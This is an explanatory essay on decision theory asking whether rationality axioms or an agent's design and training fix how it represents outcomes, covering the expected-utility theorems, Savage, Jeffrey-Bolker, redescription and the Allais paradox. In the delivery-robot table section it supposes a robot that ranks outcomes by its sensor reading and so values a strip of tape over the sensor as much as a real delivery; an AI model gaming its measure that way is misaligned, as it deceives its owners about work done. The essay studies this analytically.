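# Do rationality constraints or design and training fix how an agent represents outcomes?

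## Outcomes, preferences and the question

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what its choices will lead to. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act. It is usually a person, but economists also apply the theory to firms and animals, and AI researchers apply it to software. The theory concerns how an agent's beliefs, wants and choices should fit together, and leaves aside most questions about what is worth wanting. Its central rule is to prefer the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the option's possible results, weighted by how likely each result is.

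Nobody can use that rule without first saying what the possible results, or outcomes, are. "The parcel arrived" could be one outcome, or several that differ in when and how it arrived. Textbooks mostly list the outcomes without explaining where the list comes from. The question is whether the requirements of rational choice settle the list, so that any two agents who reason well would divide up the possibilities in the same way. The list may instead depend on the particular agent, which for a machine means how people built and trained it.

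### Acts, states and outcomes

Decision theorists usually lay a choice out as a table. In *Decision Theory*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma uses the choice of whether to spend a year living on a boat. The rows are the acts available to her, which are living on the boat and staying at home. The columns are states, or conditions outside her control that matter to the choice. Here, the boat is either seaworthy or not. An act and a state together give an outcome, such as "life on a boat, storm damage". Thoma puts the chance of a seaworthy boat at one half. A year afloat has a utility of 200 without damage and 20 with damage, while a year at home has a utility of 100 whether or not the boat is seaworthy. Living on the boat then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, which is higher than the 100 for staying at home, so she should live on the boat.

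A few pages later, Thoma calls her own table "hopelessly underspecified". She also cares whether she will have enough money for the year, but the table treats a year on the water with enough money and a penniless one as the same outcome. The problem was in the list of outcomes rather than the arithmetic, and applying the expected-utility rule did not reveal it.

### The four axioms

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive an agent's utilities from its preferences. The agent ranks lotteries, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability attached to each. A sure outcome is a lottery with only one outcome. Write L ≽ M to mean that the agent finds L at least as good as M, L ≻ M to mean that it strictly prefers L, and L ∼ M to mean that it is indifferent. The expression pL + (1 − p)N stands for a lottery that leads to L with probability p and to N otherwise.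 Four conditions, called the axioms, apply to any lotteries L, M and N.

1. Completeness: L ≽ M or M ≽ L. The agent can compare any two lotteries, if only to find them equally good.
2. Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N. The ranking does not run in circles.
3. Continuity: if L ≽ M ≽ N, then for some probability p, pL + (1 − p)N ∼ M. Some mixture of the better and the worse lottery is exactly as good as the one in between.
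4. Independence: L ≽ M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N, for every p above 0 and up to 1. Mixing the same third lottery into both sides leaves the ranking alone.

Continuity tends to look the oddest of these, since many people think ten dollars isn't worth any chance of death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the good reply that the same people will accept a small chance of death by crossing a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

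Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, from outcomes to numbers, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. For a lottery L that gives outcomes O₁ to Oₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the formula is

EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + … + pₙ·u(Oₙ).

The preferences fix u completely, apart from the choice of a zero and a unit. Utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0 describe the same agent as 5, 3.4 and 1, because one gets the second set from the first by multiplying by 4 and adding 1. (The later theories of Leonard Savage and Richard Jeffrey draw the agent's probabilities out of its preferences as well.)

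The theorem tightly constrains the utilities, but it doesn't determine the outcomes, because they are an input. The Stanford Encyclopedia's version begins "Let O be a finite set of outcomes" and holds for every such set. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which tests language models against these four axioms, also starts by assuming a finite set of outcomes.

### Splitting an outcome

Suppose a delivery robot ranks lotteries over three outcomes: the customer gets the parcel today (utility 1), a neighbour takes it in (0.6), or somebody steals it (0). The 0.6 means that the robot is indifferent between leaving the parcel with a neighbour and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance that the customer gets it today and a 40 per cent chance of theft. If nobody answers the bell, and a parcel left on the step is equally likely to be stolen or to be there when the customer gets home this evening, leaving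 it there has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, so the robot tries the neighbour. If the chance of the customer getting it were 70 per cent, the robot would leave it on the step.

We can split the middle outcome in two, according to whether the neighbour at number 12 or the neighbour at number 16 takes the parcel. If both outcomes have utility 0.6, the robot keeps all its earlier preferences and is indifferent between the two neighbours. If the utilities are 0.7 for number 12 and 0.5 for number 16, the robot prefers number 12. It still maximizes expected utility, now over four outcomes. Since the theorem holds in both directions, the robot's preferences satisfy all four axioms, so no axiom forbids the split.

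No axiom requires the list of outcomes to include "number 12" and "number 16", because the axioms apply only to lotteries over the three outcomes already on it. If a theorist adds them, completeness requires the robot to compare the two, but it can be indifferent between them.

The split can still change whether the robot counts as consistent. The robot with a favourite neighbour chooses number 12 over the 60 per cent gamble, but chooses the same gamble over number 16. On the three-outcome list, both houses are "neighbour", so it has strictly preferred "neighbour" to the gamble and the gamble to "neighbour", which is inconsistent. On the longer list, the two houses are different outcomes and its choices are consistent. Whether an agent satisfies the axioms therefore depends on both its preferences and the list of outcomes, and the axioms do not specify how to choose the list.

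### What the robot's outcomes could be

The same freedom that covers minor differences, such as those involving the neighbours, also covers differences that the robot's owner would care a great deal about. Here are four ways an afternoon might go, and four descriptions of success that an engineer might have had in mind.

| What happens | Parcel at the door | Sensor reports parcel at the door | Delivered by the canal route | Delivered by five o'clock |
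|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canal route, parcel at the door at 4.30 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| High street, parcel at the door at 4.30 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Canal route, parcel at the door at 5.20 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Canal route, parcel in a hedge at 4.30, faulty sensor | no | yes | no | no |

Each column sorts the afternoons differently. Whichever column is used, a robot that assigns a utility of 1 to "yes" and 0 to "no" satisfies all four axioms, but some of these robots are less desirable than others. A robot that ranks afternoons by the sensor column is indifferent between the first row and the last. It would rank a strip of tape over the sensor as highly as a delivery if the tape produced the right reading.

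In *Math for AI safety* (2026), the mathematician Lionel Levine also uses a delivery machine, a drone, to distinguish an agent's goals from its beliefs. The same drone can carry a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. Even a drone with a harmless goal is dangerous if its map marks a highway as the delivery address, because it will set the pizza down in traffic. The columns of the table raise the prior question of what the goals and beliefs are about.

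"How the robot represents outcomes" can mean three things that are easily confused. The first is the set of outcomes that a theorist writes down to model the robot, as in the table. The second is the differences that the robot's internal states can register. If the door sensor sends only a single on-or-off signal and the robot has no other information about the door, its internal states are the same whether a parcel or a cat set off the sensor. The third is the differences the robot cares about, in the thin sense that it strictly prefers one outcome to another that differs only in that respect. The robot can register a difference without caring about it, as when its camera records the colour of every front door but none of its choices depend on colour.

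A theorist can draw distinctions that the robot cannot register, and can miss distinctions that guide its behavior. Whether an agent can care about a difference it cannot detect is less clear. People seem able to, since someone can want her friends to be loyal, and not just to look loyal, even if she cannot tell the difference. But she can think of loyalty and the appearance of loyalty separately, and the robot would presumably need something comparable, such as one internal variable for the parcel's location and another for the sensor's reading.

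### Preference as choice and preference as a state of mind

Who gets to choose the outcomes depends partly on what a preference is, and economists and philosophers have long disagreed about that. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) distinguish two views. Behaviourists treat preferences as only a way of redescribing what people do, whereas mentalists treat them as states of mind that explain what people do and that, like electrons, are real even though they are hard to observe.

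How demanding the axioms seem depends on what we take a preference to be. If a preference is just a pattern in choices, completeness is almost automatic, since an agent facing two options has to do something. If it is a judgement that one thing is better than another, completeness is a substantial demand. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of comparing two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Many thoughtful people have no view about which is better, and it is hard to see what rule of reason they have broken.

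Two models of an agent can predict the same choices but have different outcome spaces. Dietrich and List discuss an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a dinner guest is offered a large, a medium and a small apple and takes the medium one. When the large apple is gone, the guest takes the small one. No ranking of apples yields both choices, since the guest picks medium over small on one occasion and small over medium on the other. The obvious explanation is that the guest never takes the biggest apple because that would be impolite. But a model can represent this politeness in more than one way. The guest may rank apples together with their circumstances, so that "medium apple with a larger one left on the plate" is a distinct outcome. Or the outcomes may be plain apples, which the guest ranks by size, and a rule of good manners then overrides the ranking. Both accounts predict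 the same choices.

A strict behaviourist has to regard the two accounts as the same theory in different notation, and the theorist may then use whichever list of outcomes is handier. Dietrich and List think the correct list is a fact about the agent, which a theorist can get wrong. The two accounts attribute different processes to the guest and predict different answers if somebody asks for the guest's reasons. They may also predict different choices in situations that nobody has yet observed.

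The delivery robot illustrates the mentalist's case. If one robot ranks afternoons by where the parcel is and another ranks them by what the sensor reads, the two may make the same deliveries for years, as long as the sensor works. A behaviourist can answer that preferences are dispositions to choose, and that the two robots would choose differently if the sensor failed. This is a fair answer and captures the difference that worries the owner, but it does not help with the dinner guest, because different motives could lead the guest to make the same choice of apple in every case.

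Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) defends the choice-based view that preferences are at bottom behavioural, but accepts that the view's supporters need "a limited mentalism" about the options an agent is choosing between. So even on this view, describing the options requires some reference to the agent's mind. This matters most for theorists who treat utility as only a convenient summary of preferences. In their view, an agent that breaks the axioms has no utility function. The robot with a favourite neighbour would then have a utility function on the four-outcome list and none on the three-outcome list, and it would be better to choose between the lists on firmer grounds than the theorist's convenience.

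### Candidate answers

The case for saying that rationality fixes the outcomes is that otherwise any behaviour could be defended as rational. Suppose the robot drives round the block all afternoon and ends up where it began with a flat battery. If someone calls this irrational, someone else can reply that the robot's outcomes include the journey and that it likes going round the block. If that reply is always available, expected utility theory becomes, in the Stanford Encyclopedia's phrase, "effectively vacuous or impotent as a standard of rationality". Since people do use the theory to criticize choices, the argument goes, it must place some limits on outcomes. The limits might be norms about which differences a reasonable agent may treat as mattering, or they might emerge from money pumps, which are series of acceptable trades that leave an agent with a sure loss.

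Some people in AI safety hold a version of this idea. Their coherence arguments say that capable agents will come to maximize expected utility, because agents that don't can be made to accept losses for no gain. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* finds that such arguments show some pressure towards coherence but don't prove that advanced systems must obey the axioms. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* responds to the objection that coherence is an empty requirement by arguing that it concerns utility "over some specific stuff", not over just anything. The theorem uses utility over final states of the world, and its result is substantive when an agent acts early to influence the final state. The theorem is therefore not trivial, but it assumes that utility is over final states. A defender of the rationality answer still has to show that rational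 agents must care about final states and not about the routes to them.

On the opposite view, design and training fix how an agent represents outcomes. Thoma notes that expected utility theory doesn't prescribe the content of an agent's ends, so that content has to come from somewhere else. For the robot, it comes from the engineers' choice of sensors and from a training process that rewarded some results and ignored others. A robot with no clock, and no other way to represent the time, will not care about five o'clock. It is harder to predict what a given training process will produce, and Levine lists a theory that would predict an agent's effective utility function from its training among the things still needed.

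The two sides may also mean different things by "fix": causing an agent to represent outcomes in a certain way, or determining how it is reasonable to represent them. Training can cause a robot to value sensor readings without making it reasonable to value them. Someone who believes that rationality limits how outcomes can be represented can accept that training had this effect and still judge the robot irrational. To disagree, a defender of design and training must hold that there is no further standard of rationality for the robot to fail.

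It could also be that each fixes part, but this claim is vague until we specify which part. Rationality might only require the list of outcomes to fit the agent's preferences, whatever they are. If the robot cares whether the parcel arrives by five, its outcomes must mention the time, but its builders decide whether it cares. Or rationality might rule out a few distinctions as silly, even if the agent cares about them, and leave the choice among the rest to training.

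## What the expected-utility theorems assume about outcomes

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is one of several representation theorems, which show that preferences satisfying certain axioms can be described as maximizing expected utility. The theorems differ in what the preferences are about, and some of their more technical-looking assumptions restrict which outcomes an agent can have.

### Von Neumann and Morgenstern

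Von Neumann and Morgenstern take the set of outcomes as given, but they assume that any outcome in it can be a prize in any lottery, at any probability. They also treat a lottery whose prizes are further lotteries as equivalent to the one-stage lottery with the same overall chances, so a one-in-two chance of a one-in-two chance of a car is equivalent to a one-in-four chance of a car.

Both assumptions cause trouble for outcomes that mention how they came about. Suppose someone wants to get home without having taken any risk. If "home, having taken no risk" is an outcome, then there must be a lottery that yields it with 99 per cent probability and a broken leg otherwise. Nobody could win that prize, because playing the lottery is itself a risk. A similar problem arises if someone enjoys the suspense of a second draw. If we include the suspense in the outcome, "a car after two draws" has to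 be available as a prize in a lottery with one draw.

### Savage's states and consequences

Lotteries come with probabilities attached, and most real choices don't. Leonard Savage's theory, published in 1954, derives the probabilities from the agent's preferences. It starts with a set of states and a set of consequences, which was Savage's word for outcomes. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state. If an agent's ranking of acts satisfies Savage's axioms, there is exactly one probability function P, and a utility function u (unique apart from its zero and unit), such that the agent prefers whichever act f has the higher

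U(f) = P(s₁)·u(f(s₁)) + … + P(sₙ)·u(f(sₙ)).

Here f(s₁) is the consequence of f in state s₁. We find the probabilities by looking at bets. If someone would rather win a prize on heads than the same prize on tails, they presumably think heads is more likely. This only works if the prize is worth the same to them however the coin lands.

Savage's best-known axiom is the sure-thing principle. Suppose that four plans for Saturday look like this:

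| Plan | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| A | museum | picnic |
| B | cinema | picnic |
| C | museum | football |
| D | cinema | football |

Plans A and B differ only if it rains, and C and D differ in exactly the same way. According to the principle, anyone who prefers A to B must prefer C to D, because the dry column is the same within each pair and should make no difference.

That is reasonable as long as "museum" means the same thing in both pairs. But someone might sit in the museum brooding about the football they would have played, and prefer the cinema as a distraction, without minding about a lost picnic. They prefer A to B and D to C, which breaks the principle on this list of outcomes. On a list that includes the brooding, they break nothing. (The Allais paradox is the most famous case of this kind.)

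Another of Savage's axioms, state neutrality, requires the agent to rank consequences in the same order whichever state holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a choice between cocoa and lemonade for the weekend. Lemonade is better on a hot day, so "I drink lemonade" is too coarse to be a consequence, and we have to write "I drink lemonade in hot weather". If it matters whether a friend who loves lemonade is there, we have to include that too. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* applies the same check to apparent counterexamples, first examining whether the outcomes specify everything that matters to the agent. What matters varies between agents, so a drinker who cares about many details needs longer descriptions than one who likes lemonade in any weather. The requirement makes the description of outcomes depend on the agent's preferences, but it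 doesn't settle what those preferences should be.

Savage's theory also requires states that the acts don't influence. A smoker might set up a table with columns for "I die young" and "I live to be old". Smoking is more pleasant in each column, so it comes out as the better choice, although it makes dying young more likely. The columns should instead be states such as how the smoker's body is disposed to react to tobacco. But to choose such states, a theorist must already know which things the smoker believes to be independent of smoking, and the theory was supposed to derive the smoker's beliefs from preferences.

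### Small worlds and the grand world

A description that leaves out nothing relevant could be endless. Savage used two proverbs to explain how far the theory should reach, "look before you leap" and "cross that bridge when you come to it". *Making decisions in large worlds* explains that a small world is one where people can always look before they leap. Someone who followed that proverb without limit would make a single decision about how to live, with a plan for every contingency. Savage called the setting of that decision the grand world, and thought that in practice people have to work with small worlds.

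A small-world state lumps together many grand-world states, since "rain tomorrow" covers every way in which it might rain. A small-world consequence also involves uncertainty. "I win a museum pass" is a gamble, because the value of the pass depends on things the small world leaves out. As a result, probabilities in the small world can differ from those in the grand world.

Suppose a tourist thinks there is a 40 per cent chance of rain tomorrow. A one-day museum pass is worth 30 units of utility to her if it rains and 10 if it doesn't, and winning nothing is worth 0 either way. A bet that wins her the pass if it rains has an expected utility of 0.4 × 30 = 12, and a bet that wins her the pass if it stays dry has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 = 6, so she prefers to bet on rain.

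If we model her with "museum pass" as a single consequence, it has one utility, so the rain bet can be worth twice as much as the dry bet only if rain is twice as likely as dry weather. This small model gives rain a probability of two thirds, when her real probability is two fifths. Savage's axioms don't rule out the mistake. She prefers the pass to nothing in both kinds of weather, which is all that state neutrality requires, and a probability of two thirds fits every choice she makes between bets of this kind. (The axioms also need events of arbitrarily small probability, which we can supply by adding coin tosses to the states.) So a poor choice of outcomes can lead a theorist to misdescribe what an agent believes, as well as what it wants.

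The obvious repair, splitting the pass into "a pass on a wet day" and "a pass on a dry day", creates a problem for Savage's proof. The proof assumes that for every consequence there is an act that yields it in every state, so some act would have to yield "a pass on a wet day" even when the day is dry.

### The constant-act problem

The trouble arises in five steps.

1. In Savage's theory preferences hold between acts, so the utility of a consequence has to come from a ranking of acts.
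2. Savage compares two consequences by comparing constant acts, which have the same consequence in every state. "Soaked by the rain" is worse than "warm and dry" if the agent would rather be warm and dry in every state than soaked by the rain in every state.
3. This gives every consequence a place in the ranking only if every consequence has a constant act.
4. If the agent cares about the weather, state neutrality puts the weather into the consequences.
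5. The agent must therefore rank an act that leaves it soaked by the rain in a state where no rain falls.

Gaifman and Liu (2017), in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, point out that Savage never states the assumption in step 3, although the proof depends on it. Savage also takes for granted that we can combine two acts into a new one that matches the first in some states and the second in the rest. Together these assumptions make every function from states to consequences an act.

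One of Savage's examples shows how demanding that is. John has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg, possibly rotten, on the table. He can break it into the bowl, throw it away, or break it into a saucer first. His three acts and the two states of the egg produce six different consequences, among them "six-egg omelette" and "five-egg omelette and a saucer to wash". There are 6 × 6 = 36 functions from two states to six consequences, so John has to rank 36 acts, though only three are open to him. Half of the 36 assign to the rotten-egg state a consequence that can't happen in it, such as a good six-egg omelette. Gaifman and Liu accept that John could imagine a miracle with the rotten egg, but they object that he also has to take the miracle seriously enough to rank it alongside ordinary outcomes.

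State neutrality and constant acts therefore place conflicting requirements on consequences. If an agent cares about rain, its consequences must mention rain, but then some of the acts become nonsensical. One solution is to define consequences as levels of personal benefit, which could occur in any state. This preserves the proof but leaves out which facts in the world produced the benefit, and we wanted a list of outcomes in order to identify those facts.

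Someone who declines to rank an impossible constant act doesn't seem to have made a mistake, so the demand for constant acts may be a convenience of the proof rather than a requirement of rationality. Gaifman and Liu show that most of the assumption is dispensable. They need just two constant acts, one better than the other, whose consequences are assigned utilities 0 and 1. Suppose hot weather has a probability of 0.5, and an act provides lemonade on a hot day and the 0-consequence otherwise. Suppose also that the agent finds this act exactly as good as getting the 1-consequence in some of the hot-weather states, with a total probability of 0.3, and the 0-consequence everywhere else. Lemonade in hot weather then has a utility of 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, and the agent doesn't have to imagine hot-weather lemonade on a cold day.

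The method covers only acts with finitely many possible consequences, which Gaifman and Liu think is enough for any decision a person actually faces. I would therefore call the full assumption a convenience if the method didn't still need two constant acts. Their consequences serve as the yardstick, so they must be worth the same in every state. If the tourist's yardstick is "museum pass" and "nothing", her probability of rain again comes out at two thirds. Someone has to know in advance which outcomes keep their value from state to state, and the axioms don't supply that knowledge.

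### Jeffrey and Bolker's propositions

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey did away with the separate sets of states and consequences. In Jeffrey's theory, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem in the 1960s, an agent has preferences over propositions. "It rains", "I take an umbrella" and "a neighbour takes in the parcel" are all propositions, and the agent can have both a degree of belief in each and a view about how good it would be. The desirability of a proposition p is an average over the ways in which p could be true:

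Des(p) = Des(p₁)·P(p₁ | p) + … + Des(pₙ)·P(pₙ | p).

The propositions p₁ to pₙ must be mutually exclusive and together cover every way p can be true. P(p₁ | p) is the probability of p₁ given p.

In the example of the delivery robot that prefers one neighbour to the other, let p be "a neighbour takes in the parcel", and suppose that number 12 and number 16 are equally likely to do so. If the desirability is 0.7 for number 12 and 0.5 for number 16, then Des(p) = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.6.

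Now divide number 12 further. If number 12 takes the parcel, there is an 80 per cent chance that it happens before five o'clock, with a desirability of 0.75, and a 20 per cent chance that it happens later, with a desirability of 0.5. The average is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7, as before. We can also calculate Des(p) directly from the three finer propositions, whose probabilities given p are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5:

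0.4 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.30 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.6.

The result is the same however finely we divide p, because the probability of a part given p equals its probability given the larger piece that contains it, times the probability of that piece given p. So no level of description is basic. The robot looked inconsistent when we listed "neighbour" as a single outcome, because it chose number 12 over a gamble but chose the same gamble over number 16. In Jeffrey's theory, "neighbour", "number 12" and "number 16" are separate propositions, each with its own desirability, so the two choices are consistent.

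Rationality still has something to do here. Bolker's theorem includes an axiom called averaging: if p and q exclude one another, "p or q" must not rank above both or below both. A robot that ranked "a neighbour" above each neighbour would break it. The axiom connects coarse descriptions with fine ones, without telling the agent which to use or which differences to care about. (The coarse values also shift with the agent's beliefs. If number 12 is usually away, so that the chance of number 12 given p falls to 0.2, the desirability of "a neighbour" drops to 0.54.)

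Jeffrey's theory leaves out any proposition the agent is certain is false, so the agent doesn't have to rank being soaked by rain on a dry day. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* counts this as one of two advantages over Savage's theory. The other is that the agent can have beliefs about its own acts, because "I take an umbrella" is a proposition like any other. It is controversial whether an agent can assign a probability to an act while still deciding whether to do it, but Elliott argues in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction* that this is possible.

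Bolker's theorem needs a very rich set of propositions, in which we can always split a proposition into two finer ones, for example by adding the result of a coin toss. A robot with a finite memory can't represent all of these. The theorem also needs an axiom, impartiality, that lets us tell from preferences when two propositions are equally probable. Jeffrey said frankly that this axiom "is there because we need it."

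Even then, the preferences usually don't determine one set of beliefs. Suppose an agent gives success a probability of 0.4 and a desirability of 3, and failure a probability of 0.6 and a desirability of −2. The average desirability is 0. Multiplying each proposition's probability by 1 + Des/4, where Des is its desirability, and dividing its desirability by the same number gives success a probability of 0.7 and a desirability of about 1.71, and failure 0.3 and −4. The average is still 0, and the ranking of propositions is unchanged, provided that every original desirability was above −4. The same preferences therefore fit both an agent that expects to fail and an agent that expects to succeed. *Notes to Decision Theory* (Steele and Stefánsson 2020) explains that if more than one probability function fits the preferences, those functions must disagree about which of some propositions are more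 probable, because on an infinite domain like Bolker's, two probability functions that order all propositions alike are the same function.

Economists who want to infer beliefs from choices find this lack of uniqueness unwelcome. The philosopher James Joyce thinks it is the right result, since reasonable conditions on preference alone shouldn't be enough to reveal exactly what someone believes. Adding conditions on the agent's comparative beliefs can restore uniqueness, but then the result no longer rests on preferences alone.

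### Demski's case against utility functions

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), the AI safety researcher Abram Demski used Jeffrey and Bolker's theory to criticize a view of agents that was common in the field, which he called "reductive utility". On this view, a possible world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, an agent's preferences are a utility function over such worlds, and a computer could calculate that function to any desired accuracy. If the agent cares about beauty, the function has to identify beauty from the arrangement of quarks.

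Demski's main example is a button. Pressing it on any day, however late, is worth 10, and never pressing it is worth −10. We can write a world as an endless string of digits, with a 1 on the day of the press. A program that calculates the utility would search the string for a 1, and if nobody ever presses the button, it would never finish. So no computable function over worlds captures these preferences, even though they are easy to state.

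In Jeffrey's theory, the agent needs only a probability for "I never press the button" and doesn't have to evaluate whole worlds. Suppose this probability starts at 0.1, and the remaining 0.9 is spread over pressing on each of the coming days, with half on the first day, a quarter on the second, and so on. The agent's prospects are then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. After three days without a press, the probability of never pressing has risen to about 0.47 and the value has fallen to about 0.6. The agent can repeat this calculation every morning, and will see that it should press the button now.

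The replies were mixed. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, agreed that agents shouldn't need to know microscopic physics before they can want things, but thought that Jeffrey and Bolker offered only a hint of a solution. A full solution would have to explain what language the propositions are in and how the agent revises their desirabilities as it learns. Kosoy preferred to keep the utility function and define it over people, or whatever else the agent cares about, with the physical details filled in later. In Kosoy's version of the button example, someone picks a computer program at random and presses the button on the day it halts, if it ever does. Simulating any number of days is easy, but no program can compute the probability that the button is ever pressed. So moving from worlds to propositions doesn't always make the calculation feasible.

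A commenter called zulupineapple objected that Demski had created the difficulty, because if we care only about whether someone presses the button, we need just two outcomes, "pressed" and "never pressed", and the utility function is trivial. Demski answered that an agent is likely to build its picture of the world around what it perceives, and it can only observe whether someone has pressed the button so far. Alex Mennen objected that people seem to consider how likely a result is separately from how good it would be, while Jeffrey's theory does not separate them. Demski replied that Savage's method requires either impossibly detailed outcomes or small worlds that we must keep extending, and that a theory of how to extend them consistently would look much like Jeffrey's.

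Demski later conceded that the post shows only that there is a plausibly more useful alternative to one view of utility functions. That seems right, and Kosoy's request for a language of propositions is the more important point here. Both want an agent's preferences to be about things the agent has concepts for. Averaging will keep those preferences consistent once the agent has the concepts, but neither averaging nor any other axiom explains how the agent gets the concepts.

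### What a representation leaves open

In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Meacham and Weisberg (2010) argue that satisfying every axiom of one of these theories, even on a sensible list of outcomes, doesn't show that an agent has the utilities and probabilities the theorem assigns to it. Being able to represent something in a certain way doesn't make the representation accurate. For example, we can represent a bank's cash machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, although it is a machine.

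Their other example is Sherlock Holmes, who begins as a perfect maximizer of expected utility. A blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences, understood as dispositions to act, unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how to do it, but he still acts to keep her safe. Applying the theorem still yields his old beliefs and desires, because its only input is his preferences. Such a state of mind may be impossible, but if so, that is a fact about how minds work and isn't part of the theorem.

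Meacham and Weisberg then consider two kinds of assumption that could close the gap. The first is an empirical claim that people's real beliefs and desires match the theorem's numbers, but the evidence is against it. Many people will drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. We could say that they get a special pleasure from a large percentage discount, but if we always allow ourselves such explanations, "utility is just the residue of preference once belief is factored out". The second defines "utility" as whatever number the theorem assigns. Anyone who has utilities then maximizes expected utility by definition, so it is pointless to advise them to do so, and people who break the axioms have no utilities at all.

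Behaviourists about preference can accept much of this, because they never claimed that the numbers describe anything inside the agent. It is a serious problem for mentalists, and it extends from utilities to outcomes, which the theorist had to supply before the theorem could assign any numbers. A second delivery robot could be built by copying the first one's choices into a table of situations and responses. Its preferences over the four listed outcomes would satisfy the axioms, and the theorem would assign "number 12" a utility of 0.7. But the robot would only look up its situation and carry out the listed response, with nothing inside it comparing one neighbour with the other.

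## Saving the axioms by describing outcomes more finely

When an agent's choices seem to break an axiom, a theorist can find fault with the agent, the axiom or the list of outcomes. Many philosophers fault the list and replace a coarse outcome with finer ones until the violation goes away, which is known as redescription. In the delivery robot example, this meant replacing "neighbour" with "number 12" and "number 16". Redescription is so easy that it seems to need some limit, and philosophers and economists disagree about what the limit should be.

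### The polite guest

Sen, whose dinner guest avoided the largest apple, gave a similar example with cake. A guest offered a small and a medium piece takes the small one, but takes the medium one when there is also a large piece. This violates the contraction property, or property α, which requires an agent that chooses an option from a menu to still choose it when some of the other options are removed. The guest stops choosing the medium piece when the large one is removed. In symbols, let C(A) be the set of options the agent chooses from menu A. If B is a subset of A, and y is in both B and C(A), then y must be in C(B).

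An agent that always takes the highest option in a fixed ranking has this property, because that option stays highest when others are removed. The guest therefore has no fixed ranking of the pieces. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, call this requirement more basic than transitivity, since we can't ask whether a ranking is transitive until there is a ranking.

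As with the apples, we can remove the violation by describing each outcome so that it includes what the guest leaves on the plate. "Medium piece, leaving a small one" is then a different option from "medium piece, leaving a small one and a large one". No option appears on both menus, so neither menu is part of the other and the contraction property doesn't apply.

In Sen's other example, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea. If the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, the same person stays at home. The longer menu provides information about the acquaintance, so the outcome "tea" becomes "tea in a house where people take cocaine". In the cake example, the guest learns nothing from the longer menu, which only changes which choice is polite.

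### The Allais paradox

The French economist Maurice Allais published a harder case in 1953. It involves two choices, one between p₁ and q₁ and the other between p₂ and q₂, with prizes in millions of francs.

| Lottery | Chance of 500 | Chance of 100 | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| q₁ | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| p₂ | 0 | 11% | 89% |
| q₂ | 10% | 0 | 90% |

Many people choose p₁ and q₂. Allais thought this reasonable: p₁ makes a fortune certain, whereas p₂ and q₂ are almost equally likely to pay nothing, so one might as well try for the larger prize. But no utility function over sums of money gives this result. If p₁ has a higher expected utility than q₁, then

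u(100) > 0.10·u(500) + 0.89·u(100) + 0.01·u(0),

and subtracting 0.89·u(100) from both sides leaves

0.11·u(100) > 0.10·u(500) + 0.01·u(0).

If q₂ has a higher expected utility than p₂, then

0.10·u(500) + 0.90·u(0) > 0.11·u(100) + 0.89·u(0),

and subtracting 0.89·u(0) leaves

0.10·u(500) + 0.01·u(0) > 0.11·u(100).

The two results contradict each other, whatever the three utilities are.

Allais targeted the independence axiom, but philosophers usually discuss a version with an urn of 100 numbered balls, which involves Savage's sure-thing principle.

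| Lottery | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| q₁ | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| p₂ | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| q₂ | 500 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, p₁ and q₁ pay the same. Changing that shared prize from 100 to 0 turns p₁ into p₂ and q₁ into q₂. By the sure-thing principle, someone who prefers p₁ to q₁ must prefer p₂ to q₂.

Suppose that losing with q₁ would bring regret, because p₁ was certain to pay. We relabel the zero for q₁ on ball 11 as "zero with regret" and the zero for q₂ on ball 11 as "zero without regret". The lotteries q₁ and q₂ now differ on ball 11 as well as in the last column. The second choice no longer differs from the first only in the shared prize, so choosing p₁ and q₂ doesn't violate the principle.

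It isn't obvious that the two zeros should have different labels, because in both choices, if ball 11 comes up, the other lottery would have paid 100. The difference is in what the loser can work out. Someone who wins nothing with q₁ knows that p₁ would have paid. Someone who wins nothing with q₂ and doesn't see the ball knows only that it was one of the 90 balls from 11 to 100, and with 89 of those p₂ would have paid nothing either. If the organisers promised to show everyone the ball, the two regrets should be equal, and a person whose only reason for choosing p₁ and q₂ together was regret should stop doing so.

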